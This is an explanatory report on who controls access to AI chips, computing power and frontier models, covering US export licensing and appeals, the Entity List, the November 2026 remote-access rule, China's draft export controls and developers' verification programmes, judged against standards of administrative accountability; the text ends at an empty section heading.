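# Who gets access to AI: auditing and contesting decisions about chips, computing power and models

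## What are the gates on AI, and what makes a gate accountable?

An access gate is a point at which someone can allow, refuse, limit or withdraw the use of AI chips, computing power or an AI model. The gatekeeper is the government body, company or programme that makes that decision. Gates exist because advanced AI depends on equipment that few firms can make, and because governments and developers regard the strongest systems as dangerous if misused. Some gatekeepers act under published law and others under a private contract or an unpublished policy, and people who are refused access often cannot tell which applies.

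Earlier controls mostly targeted chips. By mid-2026, governments also wanted a say in when developers release frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) and who may use them, as Li reported in *AI's new gatekeepers* (2026).

### From chip maker to user

When a university chemistry department pays for a chat service, the answers come from a model, which consists of a very large set of learned numbers called weights. The developer produced the weights in a training run, a computation that can occupy thousands of chips for months. The service also needs chips to answer each question. "Compute" is the usual word for this processing capacity, whether owned or rented.

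AI chips depend on a few companies. According to TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy*, Nvidia holds an estimated 88 percent of the world market for AI graphics processors. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them. Any of these companies can refuse a customer, and their governments can block a sale, usually by withholding an export licence, which is permission to send a controlled item, software or technology to a foreign place or person. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of goods with both civil and military uses.

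Nvidia has a second kind of power because buyers want more chips than it can supply. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has always watched how the company divides chips among its cloud customers, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays the same outlet's account of the terms for specialist firms that buy chips and rent out the capacity. These firms must tell Nvidia who their customers are and what each one needs before it allocates any chips, and Nvidia can take chips back if a firm's data centre runs late. Nvidia has not published these terms.

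The next gate is the data centre. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These owners control access for model developers as well as ordinary customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A company can also control the computing power of a direct rival. SpaceX, for example, has its own frontier laboratory and rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

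Few gates apply directly to training runs, so a government that wants to prevent one mostly restricts access to chips and rented computing power. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the think tank Chatham House, proposes adding more gates, arguing that people will find a way around any single one. It suggests compute thresholds for training, identity checks on cloud customers, and limits on who may query a model, what they may ask and how many queries they may send.

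Once training ends, the developer holds the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own machines. Some developers publish the weights, and after that nobody can withdraw the model. Others keep the weights and sell access over the internet, so they can choose which customers to admit, give some a weaker version and cut off any of them. The British defence think tank RUSI, in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), traced this practice to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. In June 2026 the US government used the same gate when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models.

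The last gatekeeper is often the user's own institution. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a case in which a developer awarded a 25-seat workspace to a research team at a US university. University policy required a review even of free AI tools. The team requested one and received an automatic ticket, but no decision in the next 18 days. The case shows that a team can pass every outside gate and still not be allowed to use what it was awarded. Lavinda was the researcher who made the request, and a single case cannot show how common the problem is.

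### Rules, decisions, withdrawals and rationing

Gatekeepers do four different things, and complaints about "access" tend to run them together.

A rule sets the same test for everyone. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but it did not grant anyone a licence. To decide a case, an official applies the test to one buyer and one shipment, and can get the facts wrong at that stage.

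Withdrawal takes away a service that a customer has usually built work on, so the case for advance warning is stronger than for a first refusal. The June order to Anthropic was a withdrawal, and the rule that BIS issued in November 2026 threatens more. Data centres that already supplied large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China got 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

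Rationing divides a scarce supply, so a buyer can get nothing without having broken a rule or raised suspicion. Both companies and governments ration. Conditions published in January in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume that goes to customers in the United States. An applicant could meet every security condition and still be refused because other shipments had used up the quota.

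Events in November 2026 show how hard the four can be to tell apart from outside. The BIS rule added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered buyers. The rule did not ban the sales, but Nvidia reportedly stopped shipments to Southeast Asia, and Dell, Supermicro and other server makers received instructions to suspend deliveries to four of the five countries, according to Morales (2026), in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. Nvidia had already made its own rule earlier that month. It wanted foreign cloud providers to meet a threshold of 51 percent non-Chinese revenue, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. If those reports are right, a buyer in Jakarta could be refused chips without any licensing officer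 having considered the sale.

Each act calls for a different objection. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), an interview study on AI in the public sector, found that challenging the decision in one's own case does not help when the underlying policy is at fault. If a bad rule would bar a buyer even when the form is read correctly, showing that the official misread it will not overturn the refusal.

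### The parts of an accountable decision

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treated the possibility of consequences as essential, though they need not be punishments. Many ombudsmen, for example, secure redress without formal power to impose sanctions.

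For a single decision at an access gate, the relationship needs seven parts.

| Part | What it means at an access gate | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | The gatekeeper states in advance what it will look for | Applicants guess, and nobody can show that a decision was wrong |
| Identified decision-maker | A named office answers for the decision | Each party sends the applicant to another |
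| Record | The gatekeeper keeps the application, the facts it relied on and the outcome | A reviewer depends on the first official's memory |
| Notice | The affected party learns of the decision in time to respond | The party waits for an answer that already exists |
| Statement of reasons | The affected party gets a written account of the rule and facts behind the decision | The party cannot correct a mistake |
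| Appeal to someone else | A person who did not make the decision can change it | Officials review their own work |
| Outside audit | An independent examiner checks past decisions against a stated standard | Patterns across many cases stay hidden |

Most of this is ordinary administrative practice. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises federal agencies on procedure. Its Recommendation 2023-5 covers decisions made without a formal evidence hearing, including many on licences and national security. ACUS asks agencies to give notice of a proposed decision with reasons, let the party submit evidence, keep officials with conflicts of interest off the case, explain the result, and provide review by a more senior official or another reviewer. Agencies may skip that review where caseload, staffing or time makes it impracticable, or where little is at stake. They should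 also check the quality of their decisions, but ACUS does not ask them to have an outsider do it.

In 1975, the American judge Henry Friendly proposed a more demanding list of procedural protections, which Ballotpedia reproduces. It includes a right to know the opposing evidence and a decision based only on the evidence presented. These two protections are the hardest to reconcile with secret intelligence.

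Gatekeepers supply these parts unevenly. Of the ten academic access programmes that Lavinda examined, nine stated at least one eligibility condition, but six did not specify how long access would last. RUSI contrasts the EU's AI Act, whose published articles set out when officials may demand information about a model or test it, with a June 2026 US executive order that uses a classified threshold to pick the models the government previews. It can also be unclear who made a decision. BIS (2026) announced that its November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the office that issues a rule may not have chosen its terms.

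A statement of reasons may also be less useful than it sounds, because the person who receives it may be unable to check it. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of a loan applicant who is told that her credit history is insufficient. She understands the decision but cannot check it. Stewart reviewed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, challengers with no access to the evidence won 1 of 11, and those with full or partial access won 101 of 109. Stewart coded the cases alone and warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which disputes reach a court, so the figures cannot prove that evidence wins cases. Even with full access, six challengers to online platforms lost because a US statute shields platforms from liability.

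### Transparency, audit and contestability

Transparency, audit and contestability are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Transparency means that outsiders can see the rules, the decisions or both. In an audit, someone who did not make the decisions checks past ones against a stated standard. Contestability means that those affected by a decision can learn of it, respond to it, and have it reviewed by someone with the power to change it.

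Canada's federal government publishes a register of its AI systems, which provides some transparency but no way to contest decisions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) analysed the whole register and found that it obscures how much discretion officials exercise and how uncertain the systems are. The study warns against registers that create only the appearance of transparency. New York City's bias audits also give people little means of contesting decisions. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) notes that the audit regime established that a procedure had been followed and left remedies to other mechanisms.

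Gaikwad and colleagues also distinguish an agency's duty from a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, in a document that states it creates no enforceable right. If an agency disobeys that instruction, the person it failed to notify has no claim under the document. US federal policy has the opposite gap. A 2024 memorandum required agencies using AI to provide both notice and appeal. Its 2025 replacement kept the appeal requirement but dropped notice, and an appeal is of little use to people who don't know there is anything to appeal.

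Decisions can also be contestable in secret. A gatekeeper could give a refused party its reasons in confidence and let a second official reverse an error, while the public learned nothing about how it treated anyone else. Similarly, an auditor with a security clearance could read a thousand licence files and find them sound without any applicant knowing.

Scholars disagree about how much contestability requires. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines it narrowly, as giving a person information they can use to demand a reversal. That is too narrow for an access gate, because a company with excellent grounds for reversal may have nobody to appeal to. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for "a credible second look", impartial and on a fixed timetable. In a private company, this could mean a separate appeals unit with an outside ombudsman, tribunal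 or regulator above it. In a public agency, it would mean administrative or judicial review on the record.

### A university refused twice

In an invented case, a public university in Malaysia orders 64 advanced Nvidia chips in December 2026 for research on crop disease. It also applies to an American developer for access to a frontier model reserved for vetted biologists. The distributor replies that it cannot currently deliver the chips. The developer sends a form email with no explanation.

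The distributor's reply could have several causes. The distributor may never have applied for a licence, or BIS may have refused one. Nvidia may have paused every shipment to Malaysia, or a larger customer may have taken the chips. The email also has several possible causes. A reviewer may have misread the project, a government order may bar foreign users, or the programme may exclude institutions of that type, as five of Lavinda's ten did.

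So the university first needs to know that a decision was made and who made it, which means notice has to reach the university as well as the distributor. It then needs to know the criteria. If the obstacle is the licence requirement itself, the university can only argue against the rule, on which BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. If the chips went to someone else, the university needs to check the order of the queue.

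If BIS did refuse a licence, the words "diversion risk" would not help the university much. Suppose the file records that one of the university's partners shares an address with a firm under sanctions. If the statement of reasons included that detail, the university could show that the firm moved out years ago. Under the standard in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, evidence of a serious possibility of error should be enough to trigger a review, even if it does not prove the whole decision wrong. The reviewer would then need the record of what the first official knew and the authority to change the result.

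Stewart would let the university go further and test the decision by asking whether the answer would change if it dropped the partner or halved the order. But a smuggler would ask the same questions and learn how to write an application that raises fewer concerns. Interviewees in *Two Means to an End Goal* worried about such gaming, and about a flood of challenges. For high-risk fields, Stewart suggests that licensed representatives run the tests, though a security agency might not trust them either. The university still cannot tell from its own file whether a similar university elsewhere got its chips, and only an auditor with access to many files could find out.

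Does BIS owe an explanation to a foreign buyer that never applied to it? Must a developer give reasons for refusing a customer, and could a court order either of them to reconsider? Someone would have to decide what a log should contain so that an outsider could check it without exposing intelligence or trade secrets, and how much of the process a government may skip when it believes it has only days to act. Where can a Malaysian university take its complaint if the American developer, chip designer and licensing office all refuse to reconsider?

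## How do governments decide who may buy AI chips or rent computing power?

In the United States the seller normally applies for an export licence, so the Malaysian university that ordered 64 chips would have no file of its own at BIS. The distributor or server maker would apply and receive the answer, and the university would learn whatever that firm chose to pass on. BIS's *Part 750*, the section of the US export regulations on licence applications, requires a successful applicant to tell the other parties what the licence covers and on what conditions, but it contains no similar duty if the licence is refused.

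### When a sale needs a licence

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the customer and the use. AI chips are judged mainly on "total processing performance", or TPP. BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operation, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*. Under the October 2023 thresholds that Mondaq reproduces, the strictest controls cover any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020, has a TPP of 4,992, just above the 4,800 threshold.

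Chips made outside the United States can still need a US export licence. For example, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can need one to be shipped to Jakarta, because BIS's "foreign direct product" rule covers foreign goods that depend on certain US technology. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule kept that provision's worldwide scope for advanced chips.

### The ninety-day timetable

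The review period starts when BIS enters a complete application into its electronic system. If BIS returns an application because it is incomplete, it treats the resubmission as a new application and the review period starts over.

BIS considers the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application, but they can waive that right for whole classes of cases. AI chips fall under "regional stability" controls, which Part 750 assigns to both Defense and State. The Treasury, which directed the writing of the November rule, has no standing right to review applications, although BIS may consult it.

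A department that recommends refusal must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. If a department sends no recommendation within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection. When departments disagree, the case goes to higher levels of review on a fixed timetable.

| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to the departments | 9 | 9 |
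| The departments send their recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| The chair of the Operating Committee, an interagency body, settles a disagreement | 14 | 53 |
| A dissenting department appeals to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 | 58 |
| That committee decides by majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| A dissenting department appeals to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs | 5 | 74 |
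| The board decides by majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| A dissenting department appeals to the President | 5 | 90 |

The total matches the overall limit of 90 days, within which BIS must resolve every application or refer it to the President. But a decision can take longer, because BIS does not count time spent waiting for more information from the applicant, for assurances from a foreign government, or for an official to check the buyer in person. If the buyer's government blocks that check, BIS can take this into account in its decision, so a university could be denied chips because of a dispute between two ministries.

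The applicant can argue its case in person at an open session of the Operating Committee, but only the departments can escalate the case to a higher level.

### Refusal, appeal and revocation

When BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must write to the applicant within five days of that decision. The notice gives the legal basis, any changes that would lead BIS to reconsider, the name of an official who can discuss the case, and the available appeal. It also gives the specific considerations behind the decision, but only "to the extent consistent with" national security and foreign policy. If the case rests on intelligence, that exception could leave the applicant knowing the legal basis for the refusal but very few of the facts behind it.

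The applicant has 20 days to answer. Unless BIS tells the applicant otherwise by the 45th day after the date of the notice, the refusal becomes final without another letter. The applicant then has 45 days to appeal.

Under Part 750, those last 45 days run from the final refusal, but under BIS's *Part 756*, which governs appeals, they run from the date on the written notice. The only written notice may be the one that BIS sent 45 days earlier. The later date in Part 750 presumably applies, since that part deals specifically with licence refusals, but an applicant would be wise to get that confirmed in writing.

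Anyone "directly and adversely" affected by a BIS action may appeal to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS. That wording seems broad enough to include a foreign buyer, though a buyer that nobody notified could easily miss the deadline. The Under Secretary can pass the case to another BIS official, refuse a hearing, and draw on documents and advice that the appellant never sees. The process therefore lacks one of the protections on Judge Friendly's list, a decision based only on the evidence presented. The appellant does receive a written decision with reasons, which must come within "a reasonable time" and is final. The refusal stands during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it.

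This second review is hardly independent. If a case had reached the highest level, the Under Secretary would be reviewing a result that a superior, the Secretary of Commerce, had already voted on. The applicant also cannot easily go to court, because Congress has barred most judicial review of export decisions.

A company that already holds a licence has less protection than one applying for its first. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice, and can order a ship to turn back or unload its cargo at a port along the route. The company can appeal afterwards, but it may already have built a data centre for chips that are now stuck in a port.

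### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign parties to whom sellers may not send controlled items without a licence. A listing affects every supplier at once, whereas a refused licence stops one transaction. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, "where appropriate", the Treasury decides who goes on the list. Under the test adopted in BIS (2008), there must be "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a risk of doing so.

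The voting rules favour keeping names on the list. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, which reproduces the committee's procedure, a majority can add a party, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote. One department can therefore block a removal that all the others support. A department that wants the company removed can appeal to the higher bodies that settle licence disputes, where a majority is enough, but the company cannot appeal to them.

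The procedure does not provide for the committee to hear from the party before voting. BIS publishes the new entry as an amendment to its regulations, and the party can then write to the committee's chair, with evidence, to request removal. The committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the request, unless all its members agree to wait. Its reply must state the decision and that it is final. The procedure does not require the committee to give reasons, and Part 756 excludes these decisions from appeal.

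The committee must also regularly review whether each entry on the list still meets the criteria, and a listed party can benefit from this without requesting it. But a party that believes it has been confused with another firm has fewer procedural protections than an exporter disputing a single shipment. BIS also lists addresses where it sees a high risk that goods sent there will be diverted, and the owner or operator of a listed address can request its removal. Such a listing could be the obstacle for the university whose partner once shared a building with a suspect firm.

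### The "is informed" letter

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The company then needs a licence for the item, customer or use named in the letter, even if the published rules would not have required one. The committee that decides who goes on the Entity List can choose a letter instead of a public listing. BIS can give the first notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days.

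The main attraction of restricting chip sales by letter is speed. In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed a letter from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricting sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China, about six weeks before BIS published a rule. BIS used this method again in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence for China. Nvidia had designed that chip to stay under the published thresholds, and it warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion.

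An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it, so that company's competitors may go on selling. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), a lawyer named Fischer complained that the items in these letters do not appear on the public control list and that BIS was not treating companies equally. A recipient can apparently use the ordinary appeal to the Under Secretary, because these letters are not among the decisions that Part 756 excludes from appeal.

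The customer is in a worse position. CM Trade Law's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) describes several related notices, including a "supplier list" letter that warns a seller about a foreign party not on BIS's public lists. A buyer named in such a letter could lose its suppliers without ever seeing its name published.

### From the Diffusion Rule to the China terms

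The rules on which AI chips need a licence have changed repeatedly, although the procedure for individual licences has changed little in years. On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. The National Law Review explained that it would have required a licence for advanced chips going almost anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three tiers. STR Trade's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* described wide exceptions for companies in 18 allied countries. Each middle-tier country would have been allocated 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also created the first US control on model weights, which applied only to advanced models whose developers keep the weights closed, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations.

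BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, two days before that period ended, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. The rule had also written some older BIS guidance into law, and according to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear whether those parts still applied. Companies could therefore read the published criteria without knowing which ones applied.

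In January 2026 BIS moved to case-by-case review of sales to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer B200 does not. According to Baker McKenzie, the main certifications concern adequate supply in the United States, third-party testing there, and the buyer's checks on who uses the chips remotely. Sales are capped at half of US volume, and the text in the Federal Register also requires that they divert no foundry capacity from chips for American users. Nvidia can plan its own orders at TSMC to meet that condition, but an independent distributor would struggle to certify that it had been met.

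### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could legally rent them in another country. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley reads the new rule on remote access as narrowing that position without fully abandoning it.

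In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the control attaches to the chip. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chip will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. BIS reviews the applications case by case. (The text uses "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence", in line with a presidential order, so a search for "AI" will miss much of it.)

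The rule also covers chips that left the United States long ago. If a data centre later begins to serve such customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Indirect access counts too, such as when a reseller trains a model for a Chinese firm. BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for shoppers or posts for social media users. According to TechPowerUp, a system that generates text, images, video or code does not qualify for the exemption.

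The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit power to control remote access directly, rather than through the export or transfer of a chip.

A separate licence requirement applies to Malaysia and the four other added countries, whether or not a Chinese customer is involved. BIS justified it by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the US export system. A buyer in one of those countries could lose access because its government tolerates evasion by other firms, even if the buyer can show that its own conduct was proper.

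BIS formally removed the Diffusion Rule at the same time, including its control on model weights. BIS had never enforced that control, so no company had needed a licence under it.

The timetable was much shorter than in 2025. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was published, with a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already in transit. Nvidia's reported halt to deliveries in Southeast Asia became public a week later, in Morales's account. BIS issued an interim final rule, so it takes comments after the rule is in force.

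Data centres that already serve Chinese companies must have "obtained" a licence by about 17 February 2027, so a pending application may not be enough. A fully contested application can take 90 days even without pauses, so an operator that applied on the first day might not get a decision until the last day. The comment period ends on 19 January, less than a month before the deadline, which leaves BIS little time to change the rule for the operators it affects most. Morrison Foerster add that BIS made "contestable" assertions about whether earlier services of this kind were lawful. Operators therefore have to consider, before they apply, whether an application might expose them to enforcement over those earlier services.

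### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

BIS set the threshold for "significant" compute at a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak "dense" speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations. Chip makers often advertise a speed twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in the calculation. Nvidia's data sheet gives the H100 a dense speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758, so 758 H100s exceed the threshold.

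| Chip | Dense speed at 8 bits (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Most chips at or below 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| Nvidia H100 (SXM version) and H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 | 20,919 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 333 |

TechPowerUp rounded the H100 and B200 figures to 750 and 330. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP because the H200's improvement is in its memory, which TPP doesn't measure.

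It is not entirely clear which chips count towards the total. TechPowerUp describes it as every accelerator in the facility. Morrison Foerster describes it as the compute that a data centre provides to the covered companies, and advises operators to consider keeping those customers' capacity separate. The second reading better fits BIS's summary, which refers to data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to such companies. An operator with 20,000 chips and one small Chinese client would need a licence under the first reading but not the second.

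The count also includes "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work over a network as one system. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any operator exceeding the threshold. It could use those chips to answer users' questions without much difficulty, though training one large model across ten separate sites would be hard.

The university's 64 chips would come to about a twelfth of the threshold if they were H100s, but the separate requirement for Malaysia applies regardless of the threshold.

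### Does anyone need permission to train a model?

Neither US federal law nor the EU's AI Act requires a developer to get permission before a training run. Existing thresholds for training compute instead require developers to notify regulators or publish information. Under the AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model passes 10^25 training operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The developer must then test the model and report serious incidents, but does not have to wait for approval. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report to the US government above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, used the same figure in defining which developers must publish safety information. China's 2023 measures on generative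 AI require a security assessment and a filing for some services when a company offers them to the public.

For Chinese companies that rely on rented American chips, the November rule works almost like a training permit. BIS wrote that it aimed to undermine their ability to train advanced models, and their supplier needs a licence above the threshold. The rule is a rough substitute for a permit because it limits the size of the cluster, not how long the customer runs it. At 40 percent of peak speed, a plausible rate for a large run, 757 H100s would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations. A company could therefore reach the EU's notification threshold without its supplier needing a licence under the remote-access control. Reaching 10^26 with the same cluster would take more than ten years.

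### China's draft controls

China has proposed controls that are nearly the reverse of the American ones. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export it would restrict, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne (October 2026), in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A foreign customer could therefore keep using a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but a company would need a licence to install it in a data centre abroad. In the same weeks BIS was extending its controls to remote use of chips and deleting its only control on model weights.

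The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The exemption is large because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

Until a final list comes into force, exporters must register exports of the technologies on the draft list in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026). A foreign firm negotiating to host a Chinese model therefore faces a registration requirement now and possibly a licence requirement later, without knowing when the change will come.

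## How do AI companies decide who may use their models?

Using a model over the internet does not usually require a government licence. The developer sets the conditions in its terms of service, checks whether a customer meets them, and can later suspend the account. Most customers notice little of this, but a company in a country the developer does not serve cannot sign up, and a security researcher who wants help writing attack code has to apply for approval.

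### Countries and owners

Anthropic and OpenAI choose the countries where they offer their services. According to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already could not use Anthropic's commercial services, and OpenAI's products were unavailable in China. In *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, Anthropic lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban.

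In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to cover ownership as well as location. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies from using Anthropic's services if they are controlled, through ownership, from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. That includes any company more than 50 percent owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered there. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data and work with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer, and that some companies were using foreign subsidiaries to get around the old rule. It also feared that they would use its models' answers to train competing models.

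The 50 percent test can be hard to apply. Suppose a Chinese firm owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a software company in Jakarta. Multiplying the stakes gives 36 percent, but the Chinese firm controls both companies. The wider wording about control would probably cover the Jakarta company anyway. A company with a 40 percent Chinese shareholder and no other large owner would find it harder to predict whether the rule applies. Anthropic did not explain in the announcement who checks ownership, what evidence it accepts or how a company can dispute the result. A company also cannot avoid the rule by showing that it has never misused the service.

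### Identity checks

OpenAI introduced an ID-based check in 2025 for organisations that connect their own software to its models. An analyst named Litan told IT Brew that the check was simple but verified organisations, not their individual users (*OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts*, 2025).

Anthropic now asks some customers to verify their identity before using certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images, but Anthropic sets the rules and can consult the records when it reviews an appeal.

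People can usually fix this kind of failure. Anthropic lists common causes, such as a blurry photo or an expired document, allows several attempts, and offers a help form if those fail. But it does not accept digital IDs, so someone without a physical ID cannot pass by trying again.

### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not put the model on general sale, but gave it to selected organisations through *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The announcement gave only open-source maintainers a way to apply.

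In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any of these partners' code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the harm an attack could cause is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but it favours organisations that are already large. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so their competitors had a commercial reason to want the same model.

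Anthropic opened a broader application process on 6 October. Its Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, each of which relaxes the models' cybersecurity restrictions by a different amount.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
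| Red Team Access | Attacking systems with permission, to find weaknesses | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The published criteria are fairly specific. A security testing firm can apply for Red Team Access with one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such evidence must have been in business for at least a year, publish information about its services, have two testers with recognised certificates, and provide either a recent example of its work or a client reference. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval. Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews every applicant "in collaboration with the US government".

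Anthropic emails its decision, and a refused applicant can apply again after seven days. Anthropic does not promise to explain a refusal or have someone else review it. A firm that forgot to attach a certificate can add it to a new application, but one that thinks the reviewer misjudged it can only send more evidence and guess at what was missing. Applicants can download a copy of what they submitted. After approval, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

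Being refused access to a restricted model matters more in some fields than in others. According to Anthropic's page on *Claude Mythos 5.2*, this restricted model has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has extra safeguards for risky subjects. The two scored 75.3 and 74.6 percent on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, so a refused chemist might lose very little, but someone who tests the security of hospital networks would constantly run into Fable's safeguards. Anthropic has a similar verification programme for life scientists, which is the kind of scheme the invented Malaysian university applied to.

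### OpenAI's Daybreak

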